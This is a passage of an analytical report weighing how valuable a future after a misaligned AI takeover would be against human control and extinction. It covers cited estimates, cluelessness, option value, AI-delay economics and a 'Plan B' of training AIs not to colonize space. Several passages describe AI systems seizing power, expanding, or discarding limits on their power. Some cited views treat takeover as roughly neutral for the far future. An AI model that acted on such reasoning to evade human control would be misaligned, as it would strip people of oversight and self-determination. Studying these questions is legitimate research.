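The score for humans with aligned superintelligence is close to 1 partly by definition, because Soares assumed that people had solved every problem of aiming the AI at what they would ideally want. This report's definition of human control also includes rule by tyrants and societies that use obedient AI foolishly. Another reader cut the chance of a good outcome by "a factor of two or so" because many competing groups might each follow short-sighted incentives. If h is 0.5 instead of 1, aliens are worth between 3 and 18 percent of a human-controlled future, and misaligned AI is still worth about zero.

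### How much value would survive a takeover?

Greenblatt compared futures controlled by himself, by humanity and by AIs. Leaving trade aside, he guessed that human control "only loses like 1/3" of the value of his own control, because many people who thought carefully would come to want roughly what he wants. He was less keen on what AIs would want, so for them "it's more like 1/9 of the value".

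The wording is ambiguous. Most likely, he meant that humans keep two-thirds of the value and the AI keeps one-ninth, which makes AI control worth a sixth as much as human control. But he may have meant that humans keep one-third, which would make AI control worth a third as much. Or the ninth may be a share of what humans would achieve, which would make AI control worth a ninth as much. Taken literally, "loses" could apply to both fractions, but then AI control would be better than human control, the opposite of what he was arguing.

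These differences have a limited effect on the choice between human control and an AI that expands. Averting takeover is then worth R(h − a). With R and h set to 1, this is about 1 on Soares's figures. On Greenblatt's, it is 0.83 if the AI is worth a sixth as much as human control, or 0.67 if it is worth a third as much, the highest fraction Greenblatt finds plausible. On these figures, averting takeover keeps at least two-thirds of the value it would have if the AI's future were worth nothing.

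Barnett's estimate would remove nearly all of them. He concluded that the value of alignment work is very uncertain for a total utilitarian and "plausibly approximately neutral", which means a and h are about equal in expectation. He did not claim that the two futures would be equally good. If a misaligned AI were equally likely to do half as well as humans or one and a half times as well, averting takeover would be neutral on average, but learning which kind of AI we were building would be extremely valuable.

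Greenblatt and Barnett disagree mostly because they expect humans to use distant galaxies differently. Greenblatt guessed that more than half of the computing resources there would go to whatever people favored after careful, altruistic reflection, and that resources used in other ways would be worth far less. Barnett expected people to keep spending mainly on themselves. If Greenblatt shared that expectation, he would have to lower h a great deal, which would raise the AI's fraction.

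Soares and Greenblatt disagree about what a misaligned AI would be like. Soares expects almost nothing we value to survive in its goals, and he expects few such AIs to be conscious. Greenblatt thinks there is some chance that they would want good things. Dai's negative estimate depends less on these points than on the weight he gives to suffering and the harm he fears an AI could do to civilizations elsewhere.

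### Takeover compared with extinction

Greenblatt ranks takeover as "somewhat worse" than extinction but well above permanently unused space. An expanding AI is worse than extinction only if a is less than s·x, the recovered share multiplied by the aliens' value per unit. If a is a sixth of h and s is Finnveden's 64 percent, aliens must be more than 26 percent as good as humans for the ranking to hold. At Riché's 84 percent, the threshold is 20 percent. But if a person's choices are no evidence of what distant copies of them choose, Riché's upper limits for s are 50 percent on Cook's assumptions and 1 percent on Finnveden's. Aliens would then have to be at least a third as good as humans in the first case and almost 17 times as good in the second. Greenblatt's ranking therefore depends heavily on aliens being common.

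The word "somewhat" also limits how good the aliens can be. If they were as good as humans, extinction would leave the region worth 64 percent of a human future, nearly four times the AI's 17 percent. If they were a third as good, it would be worth 21 percent, which fits his wording much better. His ranking probably includes acausal trade, which his fractions leave out and which he thinks accounts for about half of an AI's value. But aliens could trade in the same way, so including it would raise both values.

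Soares's odds give the same ranking, but with much smaller values. He guessed that if humans never built superintelligence, there would be a 50 percent chance that evolved aliens would overrun them, a 30 percent chance that misaligned AIs built by aliens would, and a 20 percent chance that humans would keep their region. If the same proportions hold after an extinction, these AIs would have three-eighths of whatever went to others. With a recovered share of 64 percent, the region would be worth between 0.006 and 0.04 of a Strong Utopia after an extinction and about zero after a takeover, so either disaster would lose at least 96 percent of the value.

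Greenblatt and Soares agree on the order only because each is consistently optimistic or pessimistic about both AI and aliens. Combining Greenblatt's estimate for AI with Soares's for aliens would reverse the order, because an AI future worth 17 percent of a human one is better than an extinction that leaves 4 percent or less. Using one of these numbers may therefore also mean adopting its author's view of aliens.

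Riché gives the largest estimate for aliens. In *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025), he combines his hypotheses that others will claim most of our resources and that they will use them about as well as we would. The result is the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, which holds that little value is lost if humanity never expands. In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, Riché assumes that this hypothesis is about 75 percent correct, treating the first of its two components as 84 percent correct and the second as 90 percent.

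It is unclear what "90 percent correct" means for a claim that two values are similar. The simplest interpretation is that s is 0.84 and x is nine-tenths of h, so 0.84 is multiplied by 0.9 to give about 0.76. Averting extinction then has only 24 percent of the value it would have in an otherwise empty universe. If a misaligned AI would certainly expand but create no value, averting takeover keeps its full value and matters about four times as much as averting extinction. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Riché estimated that the value of extinction work falls by 84 percent or more if our choices are evidence about those of others, which amounts to treating aliens as fully equal to humans.

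Relative to humans, Riché values aliens at least ten times as highly as Soares does in his table. Riché expects humans to be a typical species unless we have evidence otherwise, while Soares expects species that evolved separately to want very different things. The value of averting extinction is about 24 percent of the original figure if we use Riché's valuation of aliens, and more than 95 percent if we use Soares's.

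### What the 2025 debate vote measured

No large poll has posed the comparison in a form that yields a value for a or x, but one vote addressed a related question. During *Existential Choices Debate Week* (March 17 to 23, 2025), users of the Effective Altruism Forum marked on a scale whether one more worker or funder would do more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by making the future better if we survive. The organizers' round-up, *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, shows the final vote in an image, but we could infer little from even an exact average about how good an AI civilization would be.

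One problem was that a footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it would not count as extinction if an AI killed every human and lived on. In the week's *Discussion Thread*, one voter followed this definition, classed nearly all AI risk as a threat to the quality of the future, and voted against extinction work. Another deliberately ignored the footnote and voted the other way. An organizer considered changing the definition so that takeover would count as survival if the AI was conscious or otherwise morally valuable, and as extinction if it was valueless. The first voter objected that this would build a moral judgment into the question. People would also have had to decide whether a was above zero before they could tell which side of the scale takeover belonged on.

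The votes also combined judgments about importance and practicality. Several people thought improving good futures would be more valuable than preventing extinction, or were unsure, but voted for extinction work because they doubted that anyone could steer the distant future. Participants' estimates of extinction risk also differed enormously. One put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth would die out this century at about 1 percent. Another put the chance of extinction within five years at more than 50 percent unless people intervened, and suggested a short survey of voters' background beliefs, including how likely they thought AI successors were to be morally valuable.

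## Can we know whether averting takeover is good or bad for the far future?

Barnett, Soares and Dai disagree about what a misaligned AI's future would be worth, and no experiment available today could settle the disagreement. Each of them guesses either that a future under human control would be better or that the two futures would be about equally good, but a guess can be so weakly grounded that it gives us no reason to act on it. Philosophers call it cluelessness when we want to do whatever has the best consequences but have no idea which act that is.

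### When ignorance is harmless

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), describes someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes where both of them are for the rest of the day, and so which people they hold up or bump into. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the decision to help the old lady.

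Greaves points out that such effects probably won't cancel out. If each effect is as likely to be good as bad, the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of the number of effects. Among a hundred effects of equal size, the number of good ones and the number of bad ones differ by about eight on average, and among ten thousand they differ by about eighty. The benefit of one safe crossing is small by comparison, so helping the lady is about as likely to make history worse as better.

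Greaves doesn't think this should stop anyone from helping. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. We should give both stories the same probability, so they add nothing to the expected value of helping, and we can decide based on the lady's safety. Greaves calls this kind of case simple cluelessness.

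Cluelessness is complex when we have some reasons to think one act would tend to have much better distant effects, other reasons to think the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children changes the size of the population, but nobody is sure by how much, or whether a larger population would be good. These effects could outweigh the lives saved. The arguments on each side differ in kind, so we can't pair them off as we did with the dictator stories.

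*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Even if Greaves is right about the old lady, takeover is a complex case. Some of our ignorance about it is simple, such as which particular individuals would live in a distant galaxy, but the question of who would use that galaxy better is complex. People spend most of their money on themselves, but some of them care about strangers and can change their minds. An AI would have learned from human writing, but its seizure of power would suggest that its training had failed. We can't swap "human" and "AI" in these sentences and get an equally plausible argument for the other side. We also have no formula for how much a figure on charitable giving should count against a theory about training.

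Takeover is also a harder case than bednets in one respect. Bednets have a well-measured benefit, which their distant effects complicate, but the argument from astronomical waste relies on distant effects for the benefit itself. If we ignore those effects, the welfare of people alive now is still a reason to avert takeover, but we can no longer count the enormous numbers of future lives that Bostrom estimates.

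### Treating the unknown as equal

One response to ignorance is to apply the principle of indifference, which assigns two possibilities the same probability if we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Riché's Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, under which human and alien descendants are equally good, relies partly on this kind of reasoning. With a recovered share of 0.84, averting extinction then has 16 percent of the value it would have in an otherwise empty universe. If we reasoned about AI in the same way, a would equal h, and averting takeover by an AI that expands would be worth nothing to the far future.

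Barnett comes close to this second conclusion, because he found considerations on both sides and no strong reason to favor either. But that doesn't show that the expected value is near zero, since the good outcomes might be much larger than the bad ones even if both were equally likely.

Philosophers have a standard objection to the principle of indifference: the probabilities it gives depend on how you divide the possibilities. Greaves illustrates this with a bookshelf. You know that I am about to take down a book with a single-color cover. The principle gives red a chance of one half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one in ten if you list ten colors, even though you have learned nothing new about the book.

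A similar problem arises when we compare civilizations. Suppose we know that either humans or aliens would do ten times as much good as the other, but not which. If we set the human value at 1, aliens are worth either 10 or 0.1, which averages to 5.05, so aliens look about five times as good as humans. If we set the alien value at 1 instead, humans look about five times as good as aliens. With a recovered share of 0.84, averting extinction is very harmful on the first scale and very beneficial on the second. For the two civilizations to come out equal, we need a scale that doesn't depend on either of them, where humans and aliens are worth 1 and 10 or 10 and 1. Someone who already has such a scale might reasonably use it, but not knowing which civilization is better doesn't give us one.

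We can also have positive evidence of symmetry, which is much better than having no evidence. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes an example from the probability theorist James Joyce. Someone draws a coin from an urn. You don't know how biased it is, but you know that for every coin in the urn biased toward one side, another is equally biased toward the other. You should be exactly 50 percent confident that it will land heads. If humans were a random draw from the species that expand, and we knew nothing else about them, it would be similarly reasonable to expect an alien replacement to be as good as humans on average.

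But we know other things about humans that may matter, such as how they treat farm animals and that their values produced ours. Riché replied to a critic that his own conclusions become stronger the less we know, because ignorance about the effects of human ancestry brings the expected values closer together. This is plausible when we have no evidence, but Greaves thinks that no plausible principle requires equal probabilities when we have plenty of conflicting evidence. She defends indifference in cases like the old lady's, and argues that doctors rely on something similar when they interpret medical trials, but she denies that it always applies when the arguments are inconclusive.

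### Using a range of probabilities

If no single number is justified, we could use several. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), a paper on reasoning in cosmology, explains Joyce's version of this idea, called imprecise credences. Joyce represents a person's beliefs with a family of probability functions, each of which assigns a precise probability to every claim. We can think of the family as a committee. The person holds an opinion only if every member shares it, so her beliefs are no more definite than her evidence.

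Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen defends as plausible but doesn't insist is correct, we should prefer one act to another only if every member of the committee gives it a higher expected value. If the members disagree, we have no preference, and either act is permissible.

Suppose h is 1 and the AI is certain to expand. Averting takeover is then worth 1 − a, and averting extinction is worth 1 − 0.84x, where 0.84 is Riché's recovered share. The ranges below are illustrative, and each covers the expected values that different committee members assign.

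| Successor | Value of its civilization | Value of averting the disaster | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | −0.5 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.5 | Good |
| Misaligned AI | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.5 | None |
| Aliens | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.08 to 1.42 | Good |
| Aliens | −0.5 to 1.3 | −0.09 to 1.42 | None |

In the first row, the members disagree enormously about the AI, but they all think humans would do better. The verdict no longer holds if we add members who consider the AI a tenth better than humans. The verdict on averting extinction is less sensitive to such additions because aliens would take only part of the space. Human survival would be a loss only if aliens were worth more than about 1.19 times as much as humans.

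All four rows assume that human-controlled expansion is good. Any members who set h at −0.5 would think that averting takeover does harm for any a above −0.5, which includes nearly the whole range in the first row. They would also think that averting extinction does harm unless aliens are worth less than about −0.6. So someone who isn't sure that the human future would be better than nothing may be unable to conclude that averting takeover is good, even if they don't have high hopes for AI.

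Having no verdict is different from thinking that two acts are equally good. If averting takeover were worth exactly zero, an added benefit of 0.05 would make it worth doing. Adding the same benefit to the second row changes the range to −0.05 to 1.55, so the committee is still divided. Greaves makes a related point with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good meals. Most of us would happily pick either meal, but people who face complex cluelessness often feel deeply uncomfortable. She suggests this may be because it is indeterminate which act they are permitted to choose.

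Other rules give different answers. A cautious rule looks at the lowest expected value that any member assigns to each act, and favors the act for which that value is highest. In the second row, the lowest value is 1 for human control and −0.5 for takeover, so the rule favors averting takeover even though the committee disagrees. But if one member thought h might be −1, the rule would favor takeover. Mogensen thinks rationality can't require such pessimism.

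The maximality rule has its own drawback, which Mogensen acknowledges. Suppose you can take two bets on the same claim. One pays $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the other pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. Taking both guarantees you $5. Yet if your probabilities for the claim range from below 40 percent to above 60 percent, the rule allows you to refuse each bet when it comes, and so forgo the guaranteed $5.

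### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In 2025, DiGiovanni gave a further reason to think that the range should be wide, which he calls unawareness. We haven't thought of many of the ways the future could go, and we can describe the others only very coarsely. "A misaligned AI settles space" covers a vast number of different worlds, and nobody can list them well enough to average their values. A person who had never heard of misaligned AI, for instance, might try to build superintelligence as fast as possible to prevent other disasters. He thinks we may be missing ideas that are just as important.

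We can't just assume that the possibilities we haven't thought of resemble the ones we have. People tend to notice possibilities that interest them or their friends, and nobody knows whether this makes their plans look better or worse than they are. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that the unnoticed possibilities cancel out as they do in the case of the old lady.

DiGiovanni's example is research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm AI systems could do even if they were misaligned. He divides the future into four outcomes: a misaligned AI settles space, benevolent humans do, malevolent humans do, or something else happens. Suppose the research makes the AI outcome two percentage points less likely, with one of those points going to benevolent humans, 0.1 to malevolent humans and 0.9 to everything else. Suppose also that the AI outcome is worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and everything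 else zero. If the benevolent outcome is worth 2, the research raises the expected value of the future by 0.0058, but if it is worth 0.2, the research lowers it by 0.0122. DiGiovanni calls his ranges wild guesses, but sees no good reason to exclude either figure.

The second figure requires benevolent humans to do less than a third as much good as a misaligned AI. DiGiovanni suggests that humans might be unusually stubborn about philosophy, or worse at cooperating. But overlap between the ranges for the two civilizations isn't enough to leave the comparison unsettled, because many of the same unknowns affect both. For example, if digital minds can experience extraordinary happiness, both futures could be better. Suppose every member of the committee thinks the AI would do half as much good as humans, but they disagree about whether h is 0.2 or 2. Then a runs from 0.1 to 1, almost entirely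 within the range for h, yet every member prefers human control. Greaves notes that comparing two acts requires estimating only the difference in their value, which can be much easier than estimating the value of each.

This reply doesn't help with another of DiGiovanni's cases, in which a future run by benevolent humans is worth 0.6, one run by the AI 0.1 and everything else −0.2. If control research moves 0.2 percentage points of probability from the AI to benevolent humans, it raises expected value by 0.001. But if only 0.04 points go to benevolent humans and 0.16 go to everything else, it lowers expected value slightly. This could happen if, for example, the research made companies complacent or intensified a race that ended in war. So even someone who is certain that h is greater than a can be unsure whether a particular project helps.

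In a comment on Riché's series, DiGiovanni concluded that anyone who accepts this kind of indeterminacy isn't justified in calling any intervention that affects existential risk net positive or net negative for the total welfare of sentient beings. That includes interventions against takeover and attempts to let an AI take over. *Cluelessness*, which summarizes the argument, stresses that it doesn't imply that nothing we do matters, because it concerns only impartial altruism, which counts all the consequences for everyone. A person can still have other reasons to prevent a takeover.

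Greaves and MacAskill disagreed in a 2021 paper. They doubted that a reasonable set of probability estimates would include any on which work to reduce AI risk saves as little as a thousandth of a life per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this underestimates how easily such work could backfire.

### Is a best guess good enough?

Many people would answer that we should just make the best estimate we can. Greaves concedes that this may be right. On the orthodox view of probability, a rational person settles on one set of precise probabilities, even if someone else could reasonably settle on another, and then does whatever has the highest expected value. People already do something like this when they choose a career or decide whether to have children. In those cases there are also arguments on both sides and no agreed method of weighing them, yet we would worry about someone who could never decide.

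Using a range instead of a best guess can change the conclusion. If our best guess is the middle of each AI range in the table, 0.2 in the first row and 0.3 in the second, then averting takeover is worth 0.8 or 0.7. Raising the top of the range from 0.9 to 1.1 changes this estimate only slightly. Under the maximality rule, however, it leaves us with no verdict, because the committee member who thinks best of AI can block one. The result therefore depends on who is on the committee.

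No accepted theory tells us how spread out our probabilities should be. Mogensen admits that he can't prove they must be as spread out as his argument needs, and he relies on the reader's intuition that they should be. He is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which causes matter most, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are. His position therefore allows someone to look at the evidence and conclude that no reasonable person could rate a misaligned AI above humans.

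DiGiovanni objects that picking the middle of a range is arbitrary, since another equally reasonable way of describing the possibilities would have a different middle. He also thinks everyday judgment deserves more trust than judgment about the far future, because someone choosing a career can learn from other people's careers, but nobody has seen the results of a plan for the next billion years. Mogensen similarly argues that we can't check whether efforts to shape the far future succeed, and that intuitive guesses have done poorly in areas where we can check.

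*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* questions DiGiovanni's standard for preferring one act to another. He says we need grounds to expect that an idealized agent, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give the preferred act a higher expected value. The essay observes that we might be able to predict this better-informed agent's verdict indirectly, without adding up the consequences ourselves. It also mentions an objection that refusing to compare two acts conflicts with plausible principles about deferring to such an agent.

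One indirect argument for human control is that we have better evidence for expecting good from humans than from AIs. Over thousands of years, people have sometimes reflected, cooperated and extended their concern to strangers, while we have never observed an AI that held lasting power. But history also includes slavery and factory farms, and better evidence only narrows the range for h. To favor human control, the evidence has to raise h relative to a. The most direct reason to think it does, which a critic gave Barnett, is that we share more of our background with other humans than with a misaligned AI. A moral realist who expects all intelligent minds to reach the same moral truths may give this reason less weight.

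### Option value

The remaining reply is that not knowing which future is better is a reason to keep humans in charge. If it turned out that AIs with strange values would use space well, humans could still let them do so. Christiano had this option value in mind when he preferred an aligned AI, and a commenter used the same reasoning against Barnett.

Suppose a human-controlled future is worth 1, while an AI's future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2.2. The AI's expected value is 1.1, so takeover looks slightly better. But if humans keep control, find out which kind of AI they have, and hand over only to the good kind, the expected value of human control rises to 1.6. If they never hand over to the bad kind, human control is the better choice as long as they hand over in more than one in six of the cases where the AI is good. h already includes this gain, so we shouldn't add it again.

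Barnett objected that the argument arbitrarily favors the judgment of one species. Either later humans or AIs will replace the present generation, so waiting gives the choice to future humans rather than keeping it open in a neutral way. Another participant in the discussion agreed that human control preserves options only for someone who expects humanity to have an outlook broadly similar to their own and to choose reasonably. A misaligned AI could also reflect and change its plans, so its future would have some option value. To favor humans, we have to believe that they would use their options better, which is what the original disagreement was about.

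Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt that humans would use the option often enough for it to be worth much. They consider future people's choice of whether to settle space. Those people would decide better than we would only if they had better values, understood better what settlement would be like, or were more willing to act on moral reasons. To forgo settlement, they would have to meet a high standard on all three, resist strong economic incentives to expand, and coordinate well enough to stop any single group from leaving. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put this option value at just 0.07 in a rough model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9.

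They also point out that the option is missing where we need it most. People thoughtful enough to give up space for moral reasons would probably have used it fairly well anyway, while indifferent or cruel rulers would go ahead regardless. The same is true of handing over to a better successor. Humans who are foolish, selfish or ruled by a tyrant are the most likely to do worse than an AI, but they are also the least likely to notice this, or to step aside if they did. Option value therefore adds most to h when h is already high. It can raise a best guess considerably, but it does much less to persuade committee members who think that humans would do worse than the AI.

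## Which moral views and which choices does the comparison affect?

A takeover's effects on the people alive at the time barely change the far-future sum. But people who care about those effects in themselves have good reason to avert takeover, whatever the values of h, a and x.

### Reasons that do not depend on the far future

Many people think it is wrong to kill others or take away control over their lives, even if a better civilization would result. Someone with this view could believe that a is slightly larger than h and still refuse to build an AI that was likely to seize power. One of Barnett's readers compared this view to the rule against committing crimes for utilitarian reasons. The same objection would apply to a takeover that left everyone comfortable, because the AI would still rule people against their wishes.

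Barnett himself thinks alignment work is valuable, mainly because it would protect and enrich people who already exist. He compared three moral views:

| Moral view | Aligning AI with human preferences | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism about the long-term future | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the delay is for alignment |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly good in almost any scenario | Clearly good if AI poses a non-negligible risk to the species |
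| Concern for people alive now or soon | Clearly good in almost any scenario | Probably harmful if the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three |

Barnett rejects the second view because it favors humans simply for being human. He notes that, on this view, it would be worth delaying a cure for aging by a hundred years, with billions of people dying as a result, to cut extinction risk by one percentage point. He doubts that everyone dying at once would be far worse than the same people dying one by one over the next few decades, as they will without new medicine. Someone attached to humanity can answer that when people die one by one, their children and the things they cared about usually outlast them.

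The far future matters most in the last column. Under Bostrom's astronomical waste argument, it would normally outweigh anything living people lose from delay. If a and h are about equal, the argument gives no reason to delay AI to avert takeover, and those losses become much more important.

### Would delay be good for people alive today?

Barnett's one-in-three figure comes from a model in *The A.I. Dilemma* by the economist Chad Jones (2023). In the model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because beyond that point the 1 percent risk outweighs the 10 percent growth. In the United States, a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption.

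How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, well-being has an upper limit, so a life worth 6 units a year today could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. Society should then stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 (Jones says both figures are made up), society should not use the AI at all, with either coefficient.

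A second version of the model has a single risk at the start, and allows for the possibility that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks worth taking:

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Barnett's figure therefore requires either low risk aversion or a large gain in lifespan. He thinks such a gain is plausible, since an AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity should also be good at medicine. But the model compares using AI with never using it, so it is a poor guide to whether we should wait five years. Jones points out that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. Barnett also accepts that a short pause could benefit living people if it made AI much safer, though he doubts it would.

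In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates how long to wait before launching superintelligence, considering only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing them. Waiting can increase life expectancy more if safety research lowers the risk faster than people die of other causes. In most of his cases, the best delay ranges from zero to a few years. It is short if safety research progresses very fast, because little risk remains, or very slowly, because waiting barely reduces the risk. The best delay is longer if years further in the future count for less.

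A critic in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper's calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and expected people to cite it in favor of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral perspective on its own, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient deciding whether to have risky surgery, but a patient decides only for herself, while an AI company would decide for billions of people who had not agreed.

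All of this concerns how long to wait and doesn't make takeover good for people alive today. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending against catastrophes. They think the longtermist argument is unsuitable for a democratic government because following it would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

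Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion with figures. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of economic output per person. Across millions of simulations that varied the assumptions but gave no weight to future generations, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Someone could therefore regard the far-future comparison as hopeless and still want to spend heavily on AI safety.

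### Why aliens matter more for pandemics than for takeover

Work on existential risk usually aims to make it more likely that Earth produces an expanding civilization and that this civilization is aligned. Riché proposes that people who give most weight to the long-term future instead try to raise the chance that Earth's civilization is aligned if it expands.

Riché's optimistic scenario shows the difference. Out of 100 possible futures, humans align AI and expand in 50, a misaligned AI expands in 25, and nothing from Earth expands in the other 25. Earth therefore produces 75 expanding civilizations, and two-thirds of them are aligned. Riché values an aligned civilization at 1 and a misaligned one at 0, so the average is about 0.67. If the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis is 75 percent correct, aliens would produce three-quarters of that average when nothing from Earth expands, so s·x is 0.5.

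Suppose better pandemic defenses lead to a typical future with space expansion instead of a future without it. The gain is 0.67 if space would otherwise stay empty, but only 0.17 if aliens would otherwise use it. Turning a misaligned civilization into an aligned one gains 1 in both cases, because aliens would not get the space under either civilization.

Riché then adjusts for difficulty by assuming that a probability near 50 percent is easier to shift than one near 0 or 100. In his pessimistic scenario, humanity has only a 1 percent chance of aligning AI. The table shows what the same effort achieves in each area, as a percentage of what it would achieve under his proposed target.

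| Aim of the work | Optimistic, space otherwise empty | Optimistic, with aliens | Pessimistic, space otherwise empty | Pessimistic, with aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent nuclear or biological extinction | 56 | 14 | 26 | 6 |
| Alignment and expansion together | 78 | 57 | 63 | 53 |
| Alignment if Earth's civilization expands | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep misaligned AI from expanding | 0 | 56 | 0 | 19 |

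The change could redirect a good deal of money. By Riché's count, Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness were about 22 percent the size of its grants for work on risks from advanced AI. But he points out that the near-term reasons for preventing pandemics and nuclear war would remain.

Riché also speculates that some AI safety work could harm the far future by saving humanity in situations where it is especially bad at alignment. If the surviving civilization had only a 30 percent chance of being aligned, it would be worth 0.3 on average, less than the 0.5 that aliens would produce. It would be strange to let everyone die for this reason, which depends on a guess about aliens that could easily be wrong. The new target may not change much in practice. He acknowledges that both targets will favor much the same projects if Earth is almost certain to produce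 an expanding civilization, or if researchers already concentrate on alignment.

At a symposium during the 2025 debate week, a participant objected that we can shape the human future but not what aliens do. Riché replied with his comparison to random draws from one pool of species. The objection is a good reason to improve the human future, which is what Riché recommends. It is a weaker reason to prevent extinction, because aliens may be shaping their own futures just as well. If later efforts raised the aligned share of Earth's expanding civilizations from 67 to 80 percent and aliens made no similar progress, preventing an extinction would gain 0.3 instead of 0.17. If aliens improved at the same rate, it would gain only 0.2.

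### Keeping a misaligned AI at home

The last row of the table is what Riché calls "Plan B". Developers would train early AI systems to prefer not to colonize space. If the systems turned out to be aligned and willing to accept correction, the developers would remove this preference. If one of them took over instead, it would stay near Earth and leave the distant galaxies to others.

Plan B helps only if s·x is larger than a. With Riché's optimistic figures, each takeover that Plan B stops from spreading into space gains 0.5, half as much as aligning the AI would. If an AI is worth about a sixth as much as humans, as Greenblatt guesses, and aliens are a third as good as humans and recover 64 percent of the space, the gain falls to about 0.05. If aliens recover only 1 percent, Plan B loses nearly all the value the AI's civilization would have had. For someone who thinks a is negative, Plan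 B is good even without aliens, because empty space would be better than what the AI would do with it.

The preference is meant as insurance in case training fails to stop an AI from seizing power, but that training may also fail to stop the AI from seizing space. Riché thinks developers with some ability to shape an AI's values could influence its behavior in space without solving the whole alignment problem. But they would have to ensure that every copy and successor the AI built shared the preference, because a single probe without it could start an expansion. An AI that feared aliens might also settle other galaxies to protect itself.

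If the preference were too durable, it could also keep an aligned civilization at home. In the optimistic scenario, this would lose 0.5 per civilization, the same amount Plan B gains by stopping a misaligned AI. If the preference stopped 5 of the 25 expanding misaligned AIs but also 5 of the 50 aligned civilizations, the gains and losses would cancel out. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not help the people left on Earth with the AI.

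### Making a takeover less bad

Another approach is to accept that a misaligned AI might expand, but try to give it better values. Christiano's search for good successors has this aim, and Davidson's proposal to train AI in simulated companies might help. Any increase in a counts in full whenever the AI expands, however many aliens there are. In Riché's optimistic scenario, raising a from 0 to 0.1 in all 25 takeovers in which the AI expands would do as much good as preventing expansion in five of them.

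The two approaches can work against each other. The better an AI's values, the less we gain by keeping it from colonizing space, and once a exceeds s·x, Plan B does harm. Good values may also be more likely to survive a takeover than a rule against colonizing space. If Davidson is right that an AI can lack respect for limits on its power and still have good goals, it might discard the rule but remain kind. But if training that fails in one way usually fails in others, neither approach offers much protection.

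Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that giving an AI resource-satiable goals could be useful under either approach. An AI with such goals would mostly achieve them with a limited amount of space. Bostrom thinks human values are mostly like this, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. He argues that making an AI satiable, or cooperative in other ways, could be technically easier than aligning it fully with human wishes. Such an AI would have less reason to fight its neighbors and might leave them more room. It might also leave more for humans, because it would lose very little by giving up the Solar System, or even a few galaxies.
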